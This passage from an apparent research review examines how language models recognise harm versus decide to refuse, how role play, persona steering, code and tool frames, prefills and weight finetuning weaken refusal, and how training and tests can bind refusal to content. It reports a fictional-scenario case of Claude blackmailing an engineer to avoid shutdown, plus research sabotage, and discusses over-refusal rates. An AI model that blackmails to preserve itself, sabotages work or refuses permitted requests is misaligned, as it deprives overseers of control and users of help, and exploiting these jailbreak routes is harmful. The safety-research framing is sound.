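| Bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (signal lowered) | "No" |

Changing the harm signal reversed the model's stated judgment in both cases. Adding the refusal direction generally didn't change its judgment of harmless requests, which is the main evidence that this direction doesn't represent harm.

The bomb example complicates this, because the refusal direction did change the model's stated judgment, from "Certainly" to "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. The direction seems to promote refusal-like words whatever they mean in context. A reader of the blog post similarly objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the effect may be shallow and that the direction may mostly encode a tendency to produce refusal-like words.

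*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of reasoning models, avoids this ambiguity because the models express the two outcomes in different words. In a classification task, lowering the signal for perceived harm led the models to call a request safe, while lowering the signal for compliance led them to write "I cannot assist". But the perceived-harm signal was derived partly from instructions to classify every request as unsafe, so it may represent the label as well as the judgment behind it.

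### What post-training adds

If recognition and refusal are separate steps, post-training could improve either one. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their base models. Besides its attention module, each layer of these models has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's state separately. Both add their output to the state. To see how much each module contributes to refusal, the researchers estimated next-word probabilities from the unfinished state before and after it and computed

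E = log [P(refusal words) / P(compliance words)]

If refusal words go from half as likely as compliance words to three times as likely, E rises from −0.69 to 1.10, and the module's contribution is 1.79. The average contribution for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones measures how selectively the module promotes refusal.

Classifiers could already detect harm in the base models, and post-training didn't systematically make this easier. But the MLPs' selective contribution to refusal rose in all 18 pairs, and the median share of their positive contribution coming from the last quarter of layers rose from 23% to 64%. Post-training thus seems to have mainly strengthened the step from detecting harm to refusing.

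Part of the increase may reflect wording, though, because post-training teaches models the stock phrases that a list of refusal words is likely to include. The main comparison also used different prompt formats for base and chat models, but the increase persisted in all six pairs that the researchers retested on identical input.

To test whether the two steps are connected, Weng and colleagues changed the output of earlier attention modules, which shifted E. They then reset the later MLP outputs to their original values, which removed much of the shift. This suggests that information about harm passes through the later MLPs before it leads to a refusal.

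In six reasoning models, harm remained readable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs contributed little to refusal until the answer began. This result shows when refusal appears in the predicted words, which may be later than the decision to refuse. E measures the next word, and refusal words are seldom the next word in the middle of a chain of reasoning, even if the model has already decided to refuse.

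*harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory post, also suggests a change after pretraining. Harm directions from late in Olmo's pretraining had only a modest effect on the finished chat model, while directions from any stage of post-training had a much larger one. Post-training may have connected the harm signal more closely to behavior, or the later directions may fit the finished model better because they come from checkpoints closer to it in training.

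### When role play removes a refusal

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) provides a useful test of the two-step account because the harmful request stays in plain view while the text around it changes. The study tested four open models with about 8 to 14 billion parameters. Refusal rates, which initially ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% depending on the model and benchmark, fell to between 0% and 10.4% when averaged over four role-play settings.

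The researchers wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, keeping its topic and form. They then subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, once without role play to get r and once with role play to get d. The score

ρ = (d · r) / |r|²

measures how much of the ordinary difference remains. It is 1 if role play leaves the difference unchanged and 0 if nothing remains along the original direction.

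In the three models where role play removed some refusals and left others, the scores on AdvBench were as follows, averaged over the last quarter of the layers:

| What happened to the refusal | Score at the request | Score at the start of the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Role play removed it | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| It survived | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |

When models stopped refusing, most of the harm signal remained at the request, but little of it remained where the reply begins. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference vector between harmful and harmless requests kept about 99% of its usual length at the request and 29% at the start of the assistant's turn. Its direction also changed more there.

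The drop from about 0.8 to about 0.1 overstates how much this explains, because the score at the start of the turn was also low when the models still refused. The better comparison is between 0.09–0.14 and 0.26–0.30. This gap remained when the researchers excluded role-play settings with very few refusals, and they found a similar gap on HarmBench.

Position is also confounded with how much text the model has processed. Role-play instructions placed after the request can affect the signal at the start of the reply but not at the request itself. Part of the contrast between the two positions therefore follows from the order in which language models process text. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have found a failure to pass information from one position to the other. The confound is much smaller in Zhao and colleagues' study, where only fixed template tokens separate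 the two positions.

When the researchers edited the states at the start of the assistant's turn to restore the missing difference, refusal returned, in some settings for every request. This is evidence of a causal link, but they chose and tested these edits on the same requests. Another set of edits, tested more carefully, also increased refusal of harmless requests, in one case by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Such edits may make the models more likely to refuse in general instead of reconnecting refusal to harm.

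Reasoning before answering did little to make the model refuse. Under role play, Qwen3 14B complied with 97.4% of harmful AdvBench requests without reasoning and 91.6% with reasoning.

### A shift in persona

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, changed models' internal states directly rather than using role play, which changes a lot of text at once. They computed a direction for a compliant persona, a character that readily shares information, and added it while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B responded to 313 harmful requests. They then removed the component along this direction to see whether refusal returned. The table gives the results for Llama.

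| Change to the internal state | Refused | Flagged as harmful | Neither, often incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Persona added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

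When refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, more than half of the replies were neither refusals nor harmful, so most of the drop was not a switch from refusing to helping. The recovery to 96.8% is unsurprising, because removing a component at the layer where it was added largely undoes the change. The 85.9% recovery two layers later is better evidence, especially since removing a random direction there had no effect on refusal. Qwen showed a smaller effect, with refusals falling from 69.0% to 31.9%.

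Zhong and Li conclude that the persona stops the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed. Part of their evidence is that adding a refusal direction at an earlier layer didn't restore refusal, while adding it at later layers partly did. But the replies after the early addition are hard to interpret, because one classifier flagged 98.1% of them as unsafe while another judge found almost no harmful information in them (an average score of 0.01 on a 0 to 3 scale).

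The persona direction is also closely related to refusal because of how the researchers computed it. They compared instructions to share information fully with instructions to withhold it, some of which explicitly told the model to refuse. The persona direction isn't just the refusal direction reversed, since their cosine similarity was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, but "willingness to answer" may be as accurate a name for it as "persona". The study didn't measure whether the model still recognized harm, so it is evidence only about the refusal step.

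### Several kinds of refusal

The two-step account is simplest if all refusals share one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of request that a model may decline, including hate speech, questions with missing information and tasks beyond its abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

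Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions had the same effect on how often the models refused. In Gemma, all 11 brought refusal to at least 92% for requests that it should decline and at least 93% for harmless ones. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced. Some produced warnings about harm, for example, while others produced short expressions of confusion or reminders that the model isn't human. Because refusal was so close to 100% in every case, this test could hardly have revealed whether different directions make a model refuse different requests.

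In Gemma, removing the direction for any one category turned at most 14.1% of the refusals in a mixed test set into answers, while removing a direction computed from all 11 categories turned 81.1% into answers. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a core of internal features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a subject or style.

These results complicate the account of the refusal step but don't rule out a separate recognition step. Joad and colleagues looked only at the model's state just before the reply, so they couldn't test what happens at the end of the request. Their findings mean that a change of frame could weaken one kind of refusal more than another, and researchers who track only one refusal direction could miss this difference.

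The harm and refusal directions had low similarity in Llama 2 but were very similar in the eight models from the tool-call tests. The choice of token may explain some of this disagreement. *HARC* (2026), for instance, computes both directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts and changes only the token at which it reads the model's state. The directions could therefore differ because harm and refusal are separate, or because the two token positions carry different information in general.

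### Readable information and used information

A more basic objection is that a researcher may be able to read harm from a model's state even if the model doesn't use it to decide whether to refuse. Suppose a state has two numbers. In chat, a harmful request gives (4, 4) and a harmless one gives (0, 0). The later layers use only the second number, and the model refuses if it is above 2. In another frame, the harmful request gives (4, 1). A classifier that uses the first number still separates the requests perfectly, but the model complies. It would be misleading to say that the model recognized the harm and ignored it, because its refusals never depended on the number the classifier uses.

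The classifier may be detecting something other than harm. The harm classifiers in *False Sense of Security* lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy when tested on new kinds of data. Chowdhury and colleagues reduced this risk by matching the topic and form of their harmful and harmless requests, though nobody independently checked the harmless versions.

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap between reading and using more clearly by varying how much computation a model does. It studies models that pass their internal state through the same block of layers several times, where whoever runs the model can choose the number of passes. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking normally uses four passes, and the table shows how much of its usual performance it retained with fewer.

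| Ability | Two passes | One pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harm detection by a classifier, above chance | 100% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 89% | 40% |
| Difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests | 78% | 16% |

With two passes, the model helped with 20.5% of harmful requests, up from 3.8%. A classifier could therefore detect harm well before the model had done the computation that turns this information into refusal. But the researchers fitted a new classifier after each pass, so the information may have been present early in a form that the model's own output layer couldn't yet use. In the other two models they compared, refusal also didn't clearly decline faster than mathematical ability.

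To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behavior changes. Zhao and colleagues did this for the harm direction, although a large artificial change can affect a model in ways that its ordinary signals don't. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that vary their computation from token to token, used states from real requests. Replacing a harmless prompt's state at one layer with the state from a harmful request could make the reply more like a refusal, though it still addressed the original task. In a separate test, a classifier strongly identified prompts as harmful at that layer, but changing one later decision about the computation reversed whether the final answer was safe. So harm information can influence refusal but isn't enough to determine it.

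### What two steps explain

Refusal tied only to content can't explain why role play or tools reduce refusal when the harmful request is still there. A simple rule tied to the frame can explain that reduction, but not why harm remains readable inside the model, or why reinserting an assistant header brings refusal back mainly when the preceding text is harmful. These findings make sense if the model still detects harm and the frame affects how readily it then refuses. The higher refusal thresholds measured with tools also fit this account.

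Separating the recognition of harm from the decision to refuse can also explain some over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models refused some harmless requests even though their internal states at the end of those requests resembled their states for other harmless requests, so in these cases the error seems to arise after recognition. However, Weng and colleagues found that the harmless requests models refused had higher harm scores than the harmless requests they answered, though lower scores than clearly harmful requests. Over-refusal may therefore come from misjudging harm, refusing too readily, or both.

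Failures to refuse also vary. Some of the disguised harmful requests that Weng and colleagues tested had weak harm and refusal signals, while others kept more of the harm signal. The researchers also trained a classifier to choose, before each reply, whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. Across eight models, its average error rate was 30.3% when it used both signals, 35.0% with the refusal signal alone and 38.1% with the harm signal alone. The two signals therefore contain at least some different information.

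A low refusal rate in a new frame doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it but failed to refuse. In an unfamiliar language, the model may barely register the harm, while under role play it may register the harm in the request but retain little of that signal when it starts to reply.

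## Training that ties refusal to content

A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful content in new frames can try to improve how well it recognizes harm or how reliably it then refuses. Ordinary refusal examples do this only indirectly, because they reward a certain kind of reply to a certain kind of request. Better examples help. Varying the grammar of the requests lowers average compliance, and Staged-Competence makes harmful text less likely well past the opening. Other methods change what the training signal depends on by scoring the finished answer, adjusting the model's internal state, or starting during pretraining, before the model has learned a chat format. Few studies have tested whether the effects extend to frames absent from training.

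### Scoring the whole answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned either to comply fully or to refuse. When two users asked o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, it answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

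The newer method rewards the model for the answer it gives instead of for deciding correctly whether to refuse. One score, s, measures how well the final answer follows the safety policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s

Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores h = 1 and s = 0, a one-line refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general explanation with safer alternatives scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. Under the older training, the one-line refusal could have earned the highest reward.

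This formula doesn't require an apology or a chat, so a grader could score a JSON record or a program in the same way. The reward still depends partly on the request, because both scores take the prompt into account. OpenAI's policy calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

To compare the two approaches, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, sampled four answers to each and had a reasoning model grade them. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On openly malicious requests, the two versions were about equally safe, but among the safe answers, those from the safe-completion version scored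 more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer in 30%. The safe-completion version also gave a third fewer answers that reviewers rated as clearly unsafe.

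These results suggest that scoring the answer makes a model less sensitive to how a user words a request. But the two versions also differed in their supervised examples, so the reward may not explain the whole improvement. Because all the prompts came from ChatGPT, the study can't show whether the benefit extends to tool calls or code. Testing that would also require a measure other than the refusal rate, since a harmless overview is neither a refusal nor harmful compliance.

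### Raising harm and refusal signals together

The method in *HARC* acts on the model's internal state. In the paper's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, disguising a request as role play lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal, whereas a prompt-rewriting method did the reverse. Presenting the request as a coding task lowered both. Once the model was writing a harmful answer, both signals were strong for role play and rewritten requests but weaker for code. The researchers derived the harm signal for replies by comparing harmful answers with harmless answers to other prompts, so it may partly reflect differences in subject matter.

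The training tries to make both signals high whenever a request is harmful. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the harm direction and the model's state at the end of the request, and let p_ref be the similarity between the refusal direction and its state just before the reply. For a harmful request, the loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the level that both signals should reach. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both signals down to zero or below.

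For example, if m is 0.5 and a harmful request gives p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4. The 0.4 comes from the weak refusal signal, so training strengthens that signal. Similar terms apply to the model's average state over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The full loss also trains the model on written refusals and keeps its answers to harmless requests close to its original answers.

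The researchers call this coupling, although the loss doesn't make either signal depend on the other. It raises both for requests labeled harmful and lowers both for the rest, so whether they still move together in an unfamiliar frame has to be tested. The table compares coupling with ordinary supervised finetuning on the same data. The first four result columns show compliance with harmful requests under different disguises, and the last shows refusals of safe XSTest requests.

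| Model and training | Rewriting | Persuasion | Layered fiction | Code | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finetuning | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coupling | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, finetuning | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
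| Qwen 2.5 7B, coupling | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Ordinary finetuning greatly reduced compliance with requests disguised in prose, but raised compliance with code-framed requests by about 10 points in both models. This is consistent with the refusal examples having taught the models something specific to prose requests. Coupling instead lowered compliance with code-framed requests, but only by 6 to 8 points. It also reduced over-refusal, possibly because it included a term that preserves harmless answers, which ordinary finetuning lacked.

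The researchers attribute the weak result in code to the lack of a harm signal for training to amplify. They argue that when a state is nearly at right angles to the harm and refusal directions, the loss has almost no gradient and so barely changes the model. This part of the explanation looks wrong, because the gradient of a cosine similarity is largest at right angles. A simpler possibility is that the training data contained few or no requests framed as code. The researchers suggest including such requests when computing the directions.

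Adding preference tuning (DPO) to coupling lowered compliance in code to 6% in Llama and 19% in Qwen. But refusals of safe requests rose from 3.5% to 10% in Llama, and compliance with rewritten requests rose from 14% to 35% in Qwen. Someone with access to the model's weights can also easily remove the protection coupling provides by finetuning on about 160 harmful examples.

### Starting before the chat stage

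Pretraining text comes in far more forms than chat data, so safety training at that stage might be less closely tied to conversation. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested safety training during pretraining on models of 1.7 billion parameters in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and had another model rewrite the harmful parts. Moderately harmful text became explanations that added context and warnings. Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and gives a reason.

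These dialogues introduce the conversational format during pretraining, so they could tie refusal to that format even earlier. Maini and colleagues varied the format slightly by replacing "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. They also turned the dialogues into articles that teach the same moral lessons without a conversation.

The table shows the effect of adding each kind of text. All the models then went through ordinary chat training that included refusals, and were finetuned afterward on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusal.

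| Pretraining text | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons in article form added | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text was worse than leaving it in, perhaps because the model had less chance to learn what harm looks like. Maini and colleagues write that the moral lessons brought the largest gain, but in their figures the dialogues lowered compliance more, by 8.5 points compared with 5.1 for the articles. The articles still helped after the model had seen the dialogues, so text that isn't a conversation can strengthen refusal in chat. The experiment didn't include a version with fixed role names, so we can't tell whether varying them mattered.

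They also tested the models before any chat training, using harmful requests rewritten as passages for the model to continue. The ordinary base model produced harmful continuations 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on the safety data. Safety training can therefore affect plain text continuation, where there is no user or assistant. But the test used only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether the model avoids harm specifically or has become generally evasive.

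In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) add safety judgments throughout the pretraining text. They split web documents into segments of up to about 100 words and insert a short verdict from a small safety classifier after each one, stating whether the segment is safe. An unsafe verdict also includes the type of harm, and the document ends there. The model thus learns to judge any preceding text, whoever wrote it, and to stop when that text is harmful.

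This reduced harmful continuations by base models from 9.89% to 2.92%. A variant that added a short hint about how neighboring segments connect lowered the rate to 1.01%. The test used the same prompts as the earlier study, where the ordinary base model had a rate of 44%. Because the ordinary models' rates differ so much, we can't tell from the 2.92% and 11% results which method works better.

The effect did not carry over to chat by itself. Li and colleagues compared four versions of their model after chat training, with and without verdicts in each stage. The table shows the models' compliance with harmful requests when the reply was prefilled with 20 characters from a harmful answer, and when the request ended in an automatically generated string designed to prevent refusal.

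| Where the training text had verdicts | After a prefill | With the generated string |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.24% | 21.19% |
| Pretraining only | 65.45% | 22.37% |
| Chat training only | 17.68% | 4.89% |
| Both | 7.47% | 2.89% |

Adding verdicts only to the pretraining data made almost no difference to the chat model. Ordinary chat training contains no verdicts, so the model had presumably learned to write them in web documents but not in replies. This is the reverse of the usual failure, since a safety habit learned from plain text did not carry over to the chat format. Once the chat data also included verdicts, having them in pretraining more than halved compliance after a prefill.

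The method lets the model stop partway through a reply only if it keeps writing the verdicts. A strict JSON schema with no place for verdicts would prevent the model from writing them. Further training can also remove the habit, just as distillation in the chat template weakened refusal there. In the main tests, the developer mixed a few of the original chat examples into the new training data and started each reply with the tag that opens a verdict. Without these two safeguards, harmful compliance rose from zero to 20.75% after training on mathematics, and from 7% to 79.5% after training on harmful answers.

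The verdicts did not seem to make the model refuse more harmless requests. On a set of ordinary instructions, judges rated 96% of its replies helpful, compared with 93.67% for the version without verdicts. The model from *Safety Pretraining* scored 88.66% and refused, for instance, to write an advertisement for diapers in JSON. Its chat training was also different, so the pretraining text may not be the cause of its lower score.

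Li and colleagues also built an artificial medical world to test whether removing harmful text is enough. Its facts link invented compounds to outcomes, and the only harmful requests ask which compound would cause an injury. They removed every direct answer to these requests from the pretraining text but kept the facts about side effects. After a prefill, the model still gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time, because it could work backward from the side effects. Adding verdicts reduced this to 7.6%. Removing the side effects as well brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell to 53.89%, compared with 73.46% for the model trained on all the text. Refusal that follows content therefore also has to cover harmful answers the model can infer without having read them.

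### From written refusals to tool calls

The most direct way to test transfer is to train a model to refuse in one frame and measure what it does in another. Nawal and colleagues did this with the seven open models and the page-fetching tool described earlier. They finetuned each model on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool descriptions, calls or results. They then gave the models 296 other harmful requests and counted how often the models fetched the page. As a control, they again asked for a harmless summary of the same page. Before training, the models had nearly always made the call for this request.

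| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, written refusals clearly reduced harmful calls while leaving nearly all the harmless ones. The transfer was incomplete, since even these models made 28% to 51% of the harmful calls.

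Llama 3.2 3B's harmful calls fell by 36 points, but its harmless calls also fell by 19. Part of its apparent improvement may come from using the tool less in general. The training failed in the last three models. Qwen produced repeated tool-call tokens, while Granite and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool altogether, which would have looked like the best result without the harmless control.

This was a pilot with one training recipe and one random seed per model, so another run could change which models improve. The recipe may also have been too strong for some models and too weak for others. The results don't include how often the models complied with harmful requests in ordinary chat after training, so we can't tell what fraction of the new refusal carried over to tool calls.

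A separate experiment may explain these differences. Nawal and colleagues computed a refusal direction from written replies with no tool present, then added it to each model's state just before the decision to call a tool. Compared with a random direction, it lowered the call rate by 71.4 points in Mistral Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes and 5.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it by 11.9 in Qwen. Finetuning on written refusals ranked the models in the same order, with the largest reduction in Mistral Nemo and an increase in Qwen. Training on written refusals may therefore transfer best to tool calls when a model already uses a similar internal signal for refusing in words and withholding a call. The pattern rests on only four models. In the other three, the call rate with the random direction was near its maximum or minimum, so the comparison was uninformative.

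### Evidence from training against misconduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude from taking harmful actions of its own accord, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down in a fictional scenario. No user requested these actions, so the paper's misconduct rates don't apply to refusal. But the training problem is similar, because nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training took place in chats without tools, whereas the misconduct appeared when the model was using tools.

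Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the chat training had left a gap, and that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in such a story. As one piece of evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test of research sabotage when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The good behavior was partly tied to a named character, which is another part of the frame.

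Training on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in scenarios very similar to the tests reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the model's choice, misconduct fell to about 3%, and training on a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

Training on 3 million tokens of ordinary chats worked as well as training on the 85-million-token dataset, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of its behavior. In these chats, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, without using tools or having to act itself. The quality of the advice was essential. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct stayed at 19%.

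So training in chat can carry over to action, and examples that closely match a test may transfer less well than examples that explain the principle behind the behavior. This suggests that refusal training should include reasons that apply in any format. Kim and Kim's results with rationales suggest the same for over-refusal, but neither study tested whether including reasons makes refusal of harmful requests carry over to tool use.

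In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement-learning tasks in which users make harmful requests in chat, kept the requests the same, and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the task. Mixing these versions with the original chats made the model improve slightly but significantly faster on the misconduct tests. Since the tool descriptions and system prompts changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The result suggests that developers can broaden safety training without building a full set of harmful tasks for agents.

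What a model learns from a set of examples can also depend on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a description of their intended behavior, after pretraining but before alignment finetuning. Two models with identical finetuning could then end up with different values, depending on which description the documents had discussed. Similar documents might also train a model to refuse based on content instead of the chat format. However, the reported gains are in values and misconduct, and the effect on refusal outside the chat format is still unknown.

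## Tests that would tell the two apart

To test what its own model has learned, a laboratory can first measure refusal of harmful and harmless content in several frames, then follow the harm signal inside the model, and finally train copies of one base model on different refusal examples. Rodríguez and colleagues come closest to the first two steps, but they studied only tools and trained no models.

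### Step one: crossing content with frame

The laboratory starts with pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that share their grammar, length and as much vocabulary as possible. Some of the harmless requests should sound alarming enough for the model to refuse them occasionally. Every request then goes into each of these frames:

| Frame | What changes | How the model can refuse |
|---|---|---|
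| Chat | Nothing: a command in the chat template, answered in prose | In prose |
| Question | The grammar of the request | In prose |
| Plain text | No chat markers | In prose |
| JSON | The output format | In a status field, or in prose |
| Program | The output goes into a code file | In a comment or an error message |
| Tools visible | The prompt describes tools, but the answer is still prose | In prose, with no tool call |
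| Tool call | As above, but the answer is a tool call | By making no harmful call |

Each frame changes one thing about the chat baseline, except that the tool-call frame adds a change to the tools-visible frame. Changing two things at once can reverse a result. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, measured how often models followed the same malicious instruction when it came from the user and when it came through a tool. Qwen3 Next 80B followed it 16.0% of the time in a chat without tools and 41.5% of the time through a tool, which makes the tool route look more dangerous. But when the chat version had the same tools and the same scoring, the rate there was 83.7%. The first comparison had mixed up where the instruction came from with whether the model could act on it. (These were instructions planted by an attacker, so the rates don't apply to refusal of a user's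 own request.)

### Separating the effects of content and frame

Refusal rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the analysis uses log-odds instead of percentages. The logit of a probability P is ln[P / (1 − P)], which is 0 at 50%, about 2.9 at 95% and about −2.9 at 5%. For chat and one other frame, the laboratory fits

logit P(refuse) = a + b·content + c·frame + d·content×frame

Content is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Frame is 1 for the new frame and 0 for chat. (In the threshold model, b stood for the frame's push towards refusal. Here c measures that push, and b measures the effect of harm.)

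The following refusal rates are invented:

| Invented refusal rates | Chat | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, harmful requests | 95% | 60% |
| Model X, alarming but harmless requests | 20% | 2% |
| Model Y, harmful requests | 95% | 60% |
| Model Y, alarming but harmless requests | 20% | 20% |

For Model X, a is −1.4, the logit for harmless requests in chat. The logit for harmful requests in chat is 2.9, so b = 2.9 − (−1.4) = 4.3. The logit for harmless requests in JSON is −3.9, so c = −3.9 − (−1.4) = −2.5. Adding a, b and c gives a predicted logit of −1.4 + 4.3 − 2.5 = 0.4 for harmful requests in JSON. This corresponds to the observed refusal rate of 60%, so d is about zero. For Model Y, c is zero because the model refuses harmless requests equally often in JSON and in chat. The predicted logit for harmful requests in JSON is therefore 2.9, but the observed logit is 0.4, so d = 0.4 − 2.9 =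 −2.5.

Both models refuse harmful requests 35 percentage points less often in JSON than in chat, so a test without harmless requests couldn't distinguish them. In Model X, JSON makes all refusals less likely, but the harmfulness of a request affects refusal as much as it does in chat. In Model Y, harmfulness has less effect on refusal in JSON.

A large b means content strongly affects refusal in chat. A large negative c means the new frame makes refusal less likely whatever the content, as the threshold model predicts if only the frame's push changes. A large positive c means the frame makes refusal more likely. A large negative d means harm has less effect on refusal in the new frame, and if d cancels b, harm has no effect there. If refusal is bound to content, b should be large, and c and d should be close to zero in every frame.

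If the model never refuses the harmless requests in either frame, the data can't separate c from d, so the test must include harmless requests that sound alarming. The laboratory should decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as "close to zero" and collect enough replies to rule out a larger one. A small study that finds no significant difference is weak evidence for content-bound refusal.

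Replies to the same request also tend to be similar, so the full analysis needs extra terms for each request and each wording of the instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats both as random draws, which lets the conclusions extend to requests and wordings that the researchers could have used but didn't. A penalty on large coefficients keeps the estimates finite when a model refuses every request in a group. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) used a regression with such a penalty to study refusals of harmless tasks and found that the wording of the prompt mattered less than the choice of model or task.

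### Controls

The output has to add the same amount of harm in every format. Researchers can put the same text in a paragraph, a JSON field or a string in a program. For tool calls, they can use a tool that only saves a draft, so that the call adds about as much harm as writing the text.

The model also has to be about equally capable in each frame. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five models 15,401 harmful requests about images, once as a question to answer in text and once as an instruction to mark a point or box on the image. Refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for marking, depending on the kind of harm. A model that can't find the right object may mark a harmless one, and the study's judge counted that as a refusal. The researchers therefore measured marking ability separately on 982 harmless items.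 Every frame in the laboratory's test needs a similar set of harmless items.

Each frame must give the model a valid way to refuse. Shayegani and colleagues tried a system prompt that told models to refuse dangerous requests and let them do so by giving placeholder coordinates. In Qwen3-VL 8B, this raised the rate of refusal to mark boxes from 9.7% to 39.5% for direct harm, but lowered it from 15.0% to 11.8% for requests that invited a stereotype. The lack of a way to refuse therefore explained only part of the gap between frames. The same prompt also made the model refuse 43.7% of the harmless questions in one text test, up from zero. The laboratory should give the same permission to refuse in all frames, including chat, and check how often the model then refuses harmless requests.

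In every test, the same judge should record separately whether the model refused, gave harmful help or only said that it was unable to do the task. The last kind of reply can be common. Without tools, Gemma 4 12B cited only its missing tools in 44.5% of its replies to the harmless agent tasks that Rodríguez and colleagues used. People should check a sample of the judge's labels without knowing where the replies came from, as readers did for Korean answers in *Lost in Refusal* (2026). Copying each reply's content into plain text first would hide the frame from them.

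### Running the same frame twice

A model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In conversation logs analyzed in *RAW* (2026), one user sent the same yes-or-no question twice in one month and received one refusal and one answer. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) collected 20 replies to each of 876 harmful prompts from four chat models, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts produced a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, the share was still 5% to 12%, partly because the judge labeled replies inconsistently.

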